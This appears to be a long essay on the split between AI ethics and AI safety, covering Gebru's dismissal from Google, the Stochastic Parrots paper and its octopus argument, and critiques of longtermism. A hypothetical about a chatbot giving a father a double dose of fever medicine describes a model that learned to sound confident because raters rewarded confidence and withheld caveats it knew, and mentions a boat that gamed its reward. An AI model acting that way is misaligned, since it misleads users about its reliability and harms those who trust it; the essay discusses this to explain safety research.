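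In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), Gebru said that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth". She argued that people had raised it to a superhuman level, which led them to believe it was inevitable and beyond their control. She did not mention the AI safety community, but its central fear was a superhuman system beyond anyone's control, so most of its members would have disputed DAIR's starting premise.

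### What the quarrel had to do with AI safety

Many people in AI ethics concluded that companies would not police themselves. Mitchell had tried to save the paper by telling executives that publishing it would help Google argue that it could police itself. Deborah Raji, who had written about the safety agenda's neglect of real accidents, told Simonite that "true accountability needs to come from the outside". Gebru did not want companies to stop doing ethics research, but she told MIT Technology Review that there should be more independent research, government oversight, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

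WIRED's *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020) blamed AI research's mostly white and male elite and the field's dependence on money from large companies. Both criticisms could easily extend to AI safety, though neither was aimed at it in particular. Crawford had already described the people who worried about superintelligence as affluent white men, and several of the safety community's leading researchers worked for Google or OpenAI.

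The AI safety community had its own reason to be alarmed, and one of its members explained it on the day Google fired Mitchell. In *Google’s Ethical AI team and AI Safety*, posted on LessWrong, a Google employee argued roughly as follows:

- Large organisations will be able to build AGI a few years before small groups can, because they have more computing power.
- Once small groups can build it, one of them will probably create a dangerous system by accident.
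- A large organisation therefore has to build a safe one during its head start.
- Making the system safe will take extra time or make it less effective, so some middle manager will object.
- An ethics team with real influence is the natural group to overcome the objection.

The employee guessed that such a team, if it had a safety plan and was in a position to act, had at least an 80 percent chance of pushing the plan through, compared with about 30 percent for any other team. Gebru and Mitchell had tried to change what Google did, and both had lost their jobs. The employee had little interest in Gebru's work on energy use, but thought the dismissals damaged the prospects for AI safety whether or not racism had caused them. Even without those figures, if Google would not accept a critical literature review, it was hard to believe that it would delay a valuable product because its own researchers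 thought the product was dangerous.

The employee also complained that nobody else on the site had written about the case. One commenter replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with AI alignment and belonged to "a current battle in the culture war". Another had learned what mattered from the paper and preferred to avert "my eyes" from the rest. The employee concluded that people were silent because they were afraid of sounding political. This is one person's impression of one website, and people in AI safety may have supported Gebru in private or signed the petition. Still, AI ethics researchers would have found very little public support on LessWrong that winter.

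A Microsoft employee raised a more basic doubt in the same discussion, asking why ethics staff in companies would champion LessWrong's cause. Those staff worry that software will make mistakes or treat people unfairly, while LessWrong worries that it will be too good at pursuing the wrong goal. The author replied that software which makes mistakes is also failing to do what people want, and that missing this connection was perhaps the biggest problem in both fields. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had connected ordinary faults to dangerous ones in much the same way in 2016.

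Some effective altruists also spoke out. In *Google's ethics is alarming*, a post on the movement's forum, a member accused Google of going after employees who raised concerns about its algorithms. The member called this "a worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance" and said that even effective altruists were neglecting it. Some commenters objected that the post left out Google's side, including Gebru's email to her colleagues and the allegations against Mitchell. One commenter wanted Google's researchers to feel free to expose problems, but doubted that Gebru and Mitchell had been the right people for the job and welcomed Croak's call for diplomacy. Other effective altruists called the dismissals unfair, and at least one wanted the movement to give both women as much support as possible.

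Gebru had asked for comments on the draft from people who built large language models and people who might disagree with it. Dynamically Typed's *Google AI's ethics crisis* reports that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, was one of those who responded. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which he describes as "an AI safety and research company". Anthropic trains large language models, whose growth Gebru and Bender had questioned.

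DAIR and Anthropic were both founded by people who had left large AI developers. Gebru set up DAIR to study the technology from outside the industry, while Anthropic's founders set up another company inside it. Nothing suggests that the dismissals led to Anthropic's creation. Starting a company makes sense to someone who expects AGI to arrive whatever they do, since a careful developer is then better than a careless one. But a developer that promised to be careful was asking for the kind of trust that Google had lost among people who had just watched it remove its own critics.

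### Whether the dismissals caused the split

By her own account, Gebru disliked effective altruism years before Google dismissed her. At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said she had first heard of the movement "more than 10 years ago or something like that". Someone told her that its members used data to work out how to give away money most efficiently. This immediately bothered her because it seemed abstract and remote from the people around her.

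Later, but by Gebru's estimate still more than ten years before the event, an acquaintance returned from an effective altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel had given the main speech. The acquaintance told her Thiel had said that people who wanted to save the world should work on AI. The acquaintance explained that preventing a superintelligent machine from wiping out humanity would matter more than anything else, even if the chance of it happening were minute, because so many people could live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous.

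She was recalling conversations from a decade earlier, at an event held to criticise effective altruism and related movements, and her dates are vague. But older evidence is consistent with her account. After the field's largest conference in 2016, Gebru wrote on Facebook, in a post that Simonite quotes, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world". She was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". She wrote this almost two years before she joined Google and four years before it dismissed her. Crawford's attack on the superintelligence debate was also in 2016.

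Gebru said that the effective altruists she disagreed with became more powerful afterwards. When she first encountered their ideas, many AI researchers laughed at them, and she could do her work without dealing much with people who held them. In the last few years before the event, she said, effective altruists had moved to the forefront of funding and of the companies building the largest systems. She named Anthropic as an example and said she felt that they were "preventing me from doing my job". Her opinion of effective altruism did not come from the dismissal, but the dismissal left her running a small institute on foundation grants while, as she saw it, the movement's money was reshaping her field.

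## The argument of the Stochastic Parrots paper

The paper that Google ordered Gebru to withdraw appeared at FAccT in March 2021 with the subtitle "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Language models were growing very fast at the time. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google announced in January 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

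Bender and colleagues argued that building ever larger language models does harm in four ways. The models' energy use harms people who gain little from them. They are trained on more text than anyone can inspect. They produce writing so fluent that readers assume somebody meant it, and they draw researchers away from other ways of working with language. The paper does not discuss extinction or AGI.

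### Energy and who pays for it

The paper's main energy figures came from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and her collaborators. They estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Raising the model's score by 0.1 points on a standard translation scale cost about $150,000 in computing.

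Bender and colleagues cared most about who bears this environmental harm. The Maldives will probably be under water by 2100, and floods in Sudan had recently affected 800,000 people. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in these places to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The benefits went mostly to people who could afford a smart speaker and spoke the kind of English it recognised.

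Jeff Dean had complained that the draft ignored more efficient models. In the published version, Bender and colleagues point out that even these need a great deal of data and computing. Dean gave a stronger answer in April 2021, a month after the conference, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), written with other researchers from Google and Berkeley. Using Google's own records, they calculated that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the 284 tonnes Strubell's team had estimated. That estimate assumed that Google ran the search on full-size models, but Google had used small stand-ins, on efficient chips in an efficient data centre.

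The paper's most striking number was therefore badly wrong. Strubell's team could hardly have known, because companies rarely publish the details needed for such a calculation, as Patterson and colleagues acknowledged. Like Bender and colleagues, Patterson's team recommended that researchers report their energy use. They also estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3, a much bigger model, released 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than the mistaken figure for the small model. This is about as much as a passenger jet releases in three round trips between San Francisco and New York.

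Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the argument about size. Google's GShard had 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3, but training it emitted only 4.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent because the model uses only a small part of its network for each word. GShard translated 100 languages into English and improved translation from Yoruba more than from Spanish. A larger model can therefore use less energy, and it can benefit speakers of neglected languages.

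Emissions on this scale from a single model contribute little to flooding. The fairness argument depends on the total for the whole industry, which neither paper calculated. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that emissions from training would fall if the entire field adopted the best methods. Their forecast left out the energy models use to answer questions. The 2021 study cited an estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia that answering accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the work. Bender and colleagues had also warned that running a model could cost far more than training it.

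### Text that nobody can inspect

Bender and colleagues argued that even a model trained on most of the web does not learn from everyone. They followed the text from the people who write it to the finished training set, and found that each step left some people out.

OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls. For GPT-3, OpenAI collected much more of the web but filtered it to favour pages resembling the ones Reddit users had linked to. Google's training set for Switch-C dropped every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex. This removed pornography and some hate speech, but also pages where gay men called themselves "twinks".

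Training text also goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police shootings and revised articles on older ones. A model trained before those revisions keeps the earlier account, and companies can't afford to retrain a very large model each time people change how they talk about something. Bender and colleagues called this risk "value-lock".

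Testing the finished model helps only partly. An auditor has to know in advance which groups to check, and most audits started from the categories in American discrimination law. The automatic tools were also unreliable. One popular program for detecting abuse rated sentences as more toxic just because they mentioned a marginalised group. Bender and colleagues therefore wanted developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much text as they could document. A company that collects text before planning how to document it builds up what they called "documentation debt", because the collection becomes too large to document afterwards.

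Dean's complaint about bias is partly justified. As published, "Stochastic Parrots" has a lot about detecting bias and little about methods for reducing it in an existing model. But someone has to notice a bias before those methods can be used on it, and the point about audits was that nobody can be sure of noticing every bias.

Yoav Goldberg, a computational linguist, agreed with most of the paper and urged people to read it, but in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) he objected to its focus on model size. He argued that a small model trained on bad text is just as biased as a large one and can also waste energy. He feared that people would conclude small models were safe.

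Goldberg was right that most of the harms the paper describes do not depend on size, but he went too far in writing that none of its concerns was about size. The paper cites an experiment in which larger models were more likely than smaller ones to output personal information from their training text. Size also affects documentation, since a team can read and describe a thousand documents but not a billion. Gebru replied to Goldberg on social media that "size" included the size of the training data. He thought this was an odd reading of the title and added that a large collection of good text would be no worse than a small one, which is true if someone can establish that the text is good.

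Goldberg also found the paper politically one-sided. He wrote that its authors wanted models to reflect the world as they thought it should be, and never mentioned the alternative of a model that reflects how people actually use language. A model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise abuse, and a historian studying old newspapers needs a model that has learned the prejudices in them.

The paper is less open to this charge than Goldberg suggested, since it criticises the list of 400 banned words for deleting too much, including text in which people reclaim slurs. A day after publishing his critique, Goldberg added that some readers took the disputed section as a list of risks for users to weigh, and that they could accept both his view and the paper's. His objection still holds in one respect, which is that Bender and colleagues assumed, without much argument, that research should above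 all benefit the people who have had least. One commenter replied that researchers who assume bigger models are better never have to declare that as a viewpoint in their papers. The commenter had a point about the double standard, but researchers still need to defend an assumption if the readers they hope to persuade don't share it.

### The octopus

The claim that made the paper famous came from an earlier one that Bender wrote with Alexander Koller, a linguist at Saarland University. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system which learns only from text cannot learn what the text means. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

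Bender and Koller's argument depends on how they define form and meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes in a file. Meaning is the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which they represent as a set of pairs, each containing an expression and a communicative intent. To understand someone is to work out the intent from the expression. A person who hears "Open the window!" can do this because there is a window in the room and they can guess why the speaker wants it open. A language model receives only the expressions, and Bender and Koller concluded that no amount of text would supply the intents.

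They illustrated this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

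Small talk goes well, because A expects only a pleasant reply. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has noticed that B was encouraging when A wrote about similar things, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied only because she assumes that a person has read her instructions and liked them. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what sticks and bears are. When Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

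Bender and Koller used the story to argue that people supply the meaning themselves when they read fluent text, and that machines would fail at tasks that require a connection between words and things. They stated the second claim firmly, writing that a system trained only on form would fail any sufficiently sensitive test. They thought more text would not help, because people always have new things to say, and the octopus would have to memorise an endless list of replies.

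Bender and Koller's second example was a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, and then asked to run a program. They argued that the model should fail because the code doesn't show what a program does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that programmers also publish tests, which list inputs and the outputs they should produce. Bender and Koller conceded that a system built to recognise these tests could learn some meaning from them. They said the same of captioned photographs and other data that connects words to something else.

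### The parrot and its dangers

The 2021 paper replaced the earlier image of an octopus with that of a parrot. Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used the phrase "stochastic parrot" to explain why fluent text is dangerous. When people read a sentence in a language they know, they imagine someone who meant it and can answer for it. With a language model there may be no such person. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, without the clumsy wording that might have made a reader suspicious.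 Other researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist, so an extremist group could easily fill a message board with posts from imaginary supporters. Generated text that repeats stereotypes could also influence its readers and then end up in the training data of the next model.

The same claim led to the paper's warning about wasted research. In a sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018, about 26 percent cited BERT. Many researchers were measuring its performance on tests of language understanding, but its high scores could be misleading. On one test of reasoning about arguments, BERT did no better than guessing after researchers added altered examples that removed the verbal clues it had relied on. Bender and colleagues asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path". Meanwhile, more than 90 percent of the world's languages, used by over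 a billion people, had little or no support from language technology.

### What the authors recommended

Bender and colleagues did not ask for a ban on large models. They asked researchers to weigh the risks while they continued, and to change how they planned their work:

- Consider the environmental and financial costs before starting, report energy use, and judge models partly by their efficiency.
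- Choose training text deliberately, and record where it came from, why it was chosen and whom errors might hurt.
- Before building a model, imagine that it has failed and work out why. Companies call this exercise a pre-mortem.
- Find out early what the people whom the system will affect care about, including those who will never use it themselves.
- Study how models get their results, and spend less effort on raising test scores.
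- Look for ways to keep the benefits of large models without the harms. Better speech recognition helps deaf people, for instance, and a hidden mark in generated text could help readers detect it.
- Study the likely harm to society before building software that imitates people convincingly.

Most of this is ordinary caution, and it is hard to see why a company would stop its employees from publishing it. The expensive demand was to collect only documented text, which would have ruled out the way companies were building every leading model.

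### Whether models understand

The paper's critics and defenders often argue about different things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post, complains that the phrase "stochastic parrots" covers several separate arguments, so people keep using it after others have refuted some of them. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, thinks the paper should have been two papers, one on the ethical concerns, many of them valid, and another on the parrot claim, which he rejects.

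The prediction that such systems would fail was wrong. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists some of what AI achieved in 2026. In May it disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September it produced a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. In November it produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. Open problems are a good test of the octopus argument because nobody has written down the answers, so a system that only recombined familiar phrases would not find them.

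Readers' generous interpretation cannot explain these results either. Computer programs have checked some of the proofs that AI produced in 2026. These programs accept or reject each step by fixed rules and cannot fill in a missing meaning the way A did for the octopus. Mathematics is abstract, unlike the coconuts and bears in that example, but Bender and Koller allowed that communication can be about abstract worlds as well as physical ones.

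A defender can answer that the models of 2026 learned from more than text. Developers also train them on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on problems where software can check the result. Bender and Koller had said that such data might teach a system some meaning. If text alone was enough to produce these abilities, the prediction was wrong. If the extra training was necessary, their argument about form survives but doesn't apply to the models people now use, which are no longer the parrots that the paper described. Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, seems to have moved towards the second position. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she wrote in 2026 that complete "AI systems", as opposed to the language models inside them, do not count as stochastic parrots.

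Bender has changed her mind less. In November 2024 she gave a lecture called *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, and Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports her view that current AI tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. She may be right about feeling. A model can write a correct proof without wanting to tell anyone anything, so it is still an open question whether it understands in the strict sense of recovering and sharing a speaker's intentions. De Toffoli and Duede object instead that the AI proofs have not given people insight, as a proof should. That is a reason for mathematicians to be disappointed, but it doesn't show that the machine was stitching words together haphazardly.

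Several of the paper's warnings hold whether or not models understand anything. A data centre uses the same electricity either way. Training text can leave people out, private details can leak from it, and nobody can document a collection that is too large to read. Extremists would get more help from a model that understood them. Misplaced trust also remains a risk, but for a different reason. Fluent text used to mislead readers because the model was usually poor at the task, and now it misleads them because the model is usually good and they stop checking. Idrissi (2026) reports in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that models need considerable supervision even in mathematics. When one gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistakes, then reads it critically himself even if they agree.

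Of the paper's warnings, the one about wasted research depended most on the claim about understanding. It has also held up worst, because larger models led to much more than better test scores. The paper was still right to criticize the neglect of most of the world's languages, because that criticism concerned who would benefit from the work.

### Why the paper did not unite the two communities

"Stochastic Parrots" questioned the race to build larger models, so it might have appealed to people who feared where that race would end. Its concept of value-lock resembles some longtermists' fear of a regime that makes its values permanent, and the pre-mortems it proposed are the kind of planning for failure that AI safety researchers recommend. The organisers of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited the paper.

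But the two communities had opposite reasons for wanting to slow down. Bender and colleagues feared that people would trust systems that do not understand what they write, while AI safety researchers feared systems that would understand too much and become too capable to control. If the parrot claim was true, a larger language model was a more convincing illusion, and anyone who feared it as a step towards superhuman intelligence had been fooled, like A on her island. If the claim was false, the paper gave people false reassurance about the danger that the safety community wanted them to notice. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the cautious version of this reply. It argues that nobody knows which abilities can arise in a model that learns to predict the next word, so nobody should rule out a particular one.

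To show how wasteful AI was becoming, *Stochastic Parrots* cites a finding that the computing power used for the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. One of the two people behind that finding was Dario Amodei, who had also led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. To someone in AI safety who expected more computing power to produce more capable machines, the same figure was a warning that such machines were coming.

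The difference matters when people ask for medical advice. Suppose a father in Nairobi asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine to give his two-year-old. The answer is clear, kind and confident, but the dose is twice what it should be. Most of the training text describes the American version of the medicine, and the one in his bottle is twice as strong.

A researcher who follows Bender and colleagues would say that the model produced text that looked like a prescription, and that the father read it as if it came from a doctor. The researcher would also say that the training text left out people like him, and that nobody at the company checked the advice or will take responsibility for it. They would recommend keeping general chatbots from answering such questions. A hospital could instead offer a narrower tool, based on documented sources for the medicines sold locally, with a named clinician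 responsible for it. Bender (2023) made a similar argument in a lecture at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, saying there were "almost no appropriate use cases" for language models. Greater accuracy would not be enough for her side, because a father who has had fifty good answers will not check the next one.

An AI safety researcher would ask what the training rewarded. If the people who rated the model's answers preferred confident ones, the model learned to sound confident, much as OpenAI's boat learned to circle the lagoon. It might have information about the medicine's different strengths and still not mention them. The remedy is to reward the model for asking which bottle the father has, test whether it expresses uncertainty when it should, and develop ways for people to check its advice on subjects beyond their own knowledge. The overdose is serious in itself, and it is also an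 early sign of a fault that could be much worse in a system that controls a whole hospital.

A health regulator could require both remedies, a responsible clinician and a test for overconfidence. But the two researchers would disagree again if the company released a better model that asked about the bottle and made fewer mistakes than a pediatrician. The first would have to admit that the advice had improved, but would still want to know who answers for the remaining mistakes and whose children they harm. The second might be more worried than before, because doctors would soon stop checking a system they could no longer correct.

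## The case against longtermism, 2021 to 2022

In 2016 Kate Crawford argued that people who worried about superintelligence were worrying about the wrong dangers. In 2021 critics began to attack the moral philosophy that they believed had led to this mistake. Their main target was strong longtermism, which holds that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. This made the disagreement harder to settle, because an AI safety researcher could answer Crawford by taking more interest in biased software, but that would not satisfy a critic who thought the researcher's values made living people expendable.

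### The argument from future lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and arriving a few decades late loses little compared with never arriving. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

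He made the argument again, this time without leaving Earth, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed that a life usually has positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumed that it makes no difference when a life takes place, or whether the person already exists. The rest is multiplication:

- Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.
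- Someone reduces the risk of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million.
- The expected value of an outcome is its value multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-100-million share of 10¹⁶ lives is 100 million lives.

A reduction ten times larger, or 1 in 10 million, would match saving a billion living people, and any larger reduction would outweigh it.

Bostrom also considered a future in which most minds run on computers, with room for at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would then save 10³⁰ expected lives. Bostrom wrote that such a reduction was worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", but his own figures give a value ten billion times larger.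 An error of this size does not affect his conclusion, which might reasonably lead a reader to distrust the method.

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, applied this reasoning to the question of where to give money. As Thornley explains in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they began with a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century, which gives 100 trillion expected lives. Because people might also settle space or create digital minds, they thought any reasonable estimate would be at least 10²⁴.

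The table applies both estimates to three ways of spending money. The best charities working on present problems save about 0.025 lives per $100.

| Spending | Reduction in risk | Lives per $100, if 10²⁴ are to come | Lives per $100, if 100 trillion are to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion to find the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
| $250 billion on health systems, against pandemics | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 0.02 |
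| $1 billion on making superintelligent AI safe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 100 |

With the smaller population, asteroid detection does far worse than the best charities, and pandemic prevention does slightly worse. Assuming a 1 percent chance that humanity lasts a billion years would put pandemic prevention ahead again. Spending on AI does better than the best charities with either population, but nobody can check the figure of 1 in 100,000 against past cases.

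Greaves and MacAskill considered the reliance on tiny probabilities one of the most pressing objections to their view. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for preferring a minute chance of an enormous good to the near certainty of helping many people. But rejecting fanaticism also has implausible results. Most people would give up a certain rescue of a thousand people for a 99 percent chance of rescuing a million. If they keep accepting a 1 percent lower chance of a far larger rescue, after about 2,000 steps they are left with a chance of two in a billion. To avoid this, they must at some point turn down a vastly larger rescue because its probability is 1 percent lower. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively concluded that the objection fails, partly because of these results and partly because the real probabilities may not be so small.

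### Torres's objections

In July 2021, Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at CSER in Cambridge, brought these numbers to a wider audience in the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Greaves and MacAskill had written that, with 10¹⁴ lives to come, reducing extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point was as valuable as saving a million lives. Torres imagined the pair in front of two buttons, one that would save a million living people and another that would very slightly raise the chance that 10¹⁴ people come to exist in the far future. Torres wrote that, on their view, they would have to flip a coin to decide which button to press.

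The example depends on Bostrom's assumption that it makes no difference whether a person already exists. Torres agreed that people matter equally whenever they live, and that the living should make sacrifices for distant generations. But Torres rejected the idea that bringing new people into existence is as good as saving people who are already alive. A girl born in Bangladesh in 2150 will suffer if she loses her home to the sea, but someone who never exists does not suffer. Torres advised people to "care about the long term" without being longtermists.

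Torres's main practical example was climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to research on existential risk, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario, in which warming causes further warming. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. If what matters is humanity's whole future, a flood that drives 18 million Bangladeshis from their homes hardly counts if humanity recovers. Bostrom had called even the world wars "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Tallinn also thought that getting AI right would make the other risks much easier to manage, which gave donors another reason to fund AI work ahead of climate work.

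Torres also quoted a 2013 doctoral thesis by Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw grants to Bostrom's institute. Beckstead wrote that it now seemed to him substantially more important to save a life in a rich country than in a poor one, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres said that this reasoning ignored the colonial history that had made many countries poor, and argued that it supported white supremacy. The passage conflicted more sharply than most longtermist writing with the principle, common in AI ethics, that people with the heaviest burdens should come first.

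Torres's most serious charge was that a powerful person might act on the claim that a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth billions of lives, which could make almost any crime seem justified. The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström had worried about what would happen if political leaders took Bostrom's argument seriously.

In a longer essay for Aeon later in 2021, Torres argued that longtermists' idea of humanity's "potential" combined transhumanism (which favours using technology to change human nature), expansion into space, and something close to total utilitarianism (which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being). Torres also thought that longtermism was self-defeating, because the technology it relied on was more likely to destroy humanity than to save it.

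### How longtermists replied

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Torres of leaving out conditions that philosophers attached to their claims. One example is a line by Bostrom, which Torres quoted, that gives existential risk reduction all of the top four places in a ranking of priorities. But Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and according to the post he is not a utilitarian. In 2013 he called his principle of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb at best, since there are other moral ends.

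The post is right about that quotation. But Bostrom also wrote that a moral case could be made for ranking existential risk reduction strictly above every other global public good, and he warned against wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres overstated how firmly Bostrom held the conclusion, but did not invent it.

Longtermists also deny that their view lets anyone sacrifice living people. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about what people should do applies only to actions that demand little of the person and violate no serious moral constraint. It therefore covers donating to prevent pandemics but not killing a million people to reduce extinction risk. According to the post, longtermist organisations also publish warnings against doing harm for a good cause, and Häggström supports longtermism and resented the way Torres used his remark.

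These limits answer the charge about atrocities better than the charge about neglect. Neither of Torres's buttons kills anyone, and a donor who funds AI research with money that could have saved a child from malaria breaks none of the usual moral constraints. By Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning, that donor has chosen well.

The post's answer to the charge of neglect is that longtermists controlled very little money. They spent about $200 million a year, while philanthropists gave $5 billion to $9 billion for work on climate change and the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream. Longtermists were asking where the next dollar would do the most good, and the post's author thought almost all of them wanted society to spend much more on the climate. This was a reasonable defence of what longtermists were doing in 2021. But Greaves and MacAskill themselves thought that many priorities would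 change if many people adopted their view, so it was fair of Torres to ask what a longtermist government would neglect.

The post also defends Beckstead. The passage came from a 198-page thesis, and while writing it he gave thousands of dollars to poverty charities from an income of about $20,000 a year. Money goes further in poor countries, so other things are not equal. That explains why his comparison did not lead him to favour the rich in practice, but someone can still object to ranking rescues by the victims' productivity.

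According to the post, longtermists disagree about transhumanism and space, and humanity's "potential" means first of all the people who would get to live. In its thought experiment, everyone on Earth turns out to be sterile. Many would grieve for the children they had wanted, but there would be a further loss because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Many people share that intuition. It supports the view that an empty future is bad, which is a much weaker claim than that a small chance of preventing one outweighs a billion lives.

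### A complaint from inside the field

In December 2021 two existential risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of CSER, published a different criticism in *Democratising Risk*. Cremer and Kemp (2021) called the study of human extinction vital. They objected that the field's most influential approach, which they named "techno-utopian", mixed that study with one contested idea of a good future.

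Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any future in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest possible control over nature. A nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of sustainable, equal living without major technological progress would therefore both be existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp suspected that few people would put these two outcomes in the same category. They cited a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another survey, 90 percent of the 760 transhumanists who responded were men.

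Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unpopular theory may be true. They argued that it is dangerous to let a small and unusual group decide which risks humanity should take, since nobody knows which moral theory is correct. They wanted more diverse researchers and public deliberation about policy. A longtermist can reply that future people are the largest group without a vote and that a survey of the living leaves them out, but this does not justify letting a few philosophers and donors decide for them.

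On method, Cremer and Kemp argued that nobody could apply the field's definitions consistently. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, but he doesn't say how much of it must be lost. He wants humanity to make itself safe before holding a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp asked how anyone could identify threats to something that nobody had yet defined. Journalists had repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction, although it also covered other permanent losses. Cremer and Kemp proposed studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethical question of which future is best. A risk analyst could then estimate the chance of a deadly pandemic without taking a position on digital minds.

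Cremer and Kemp thought this confusion of values with evidence affected AI policy. Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommended research into safe AGI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Existential risk researchers were often willing to stop dangerous biology experiments. Cremer and Kemp suggested that they might treat AI differently because they wanted it, since the techno-utopian future needs advanced AI but not more infectious viruses. Ord's recommendation looks stranger given Bostrom's calculation that a one-percentage-point gain in safety was worth millions of years of delay.

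The forum post replied to Torres that many longtermists would slow technology down if they could, but that they could not do so alone. It argued that campaigning for a pause would probably lose them the chance to make the technology safer, including through their work with safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. People who had watched Google dismiss Gebru and Mitchell had reason to doubt this practical judgement about influence.

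Cremer and Kemp also listed the field's rich backers. Elon Musk had funded the Future of Humanity Institute and sat on CSER's advisory board, and Tallinn had co-founded CSER. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given the institute more than $14 million. When Cremer and Kemp (2024) published the paper as a book chapter, they called the approach undemocratic partly because it suited elites who were themselves contributing to existential risk.

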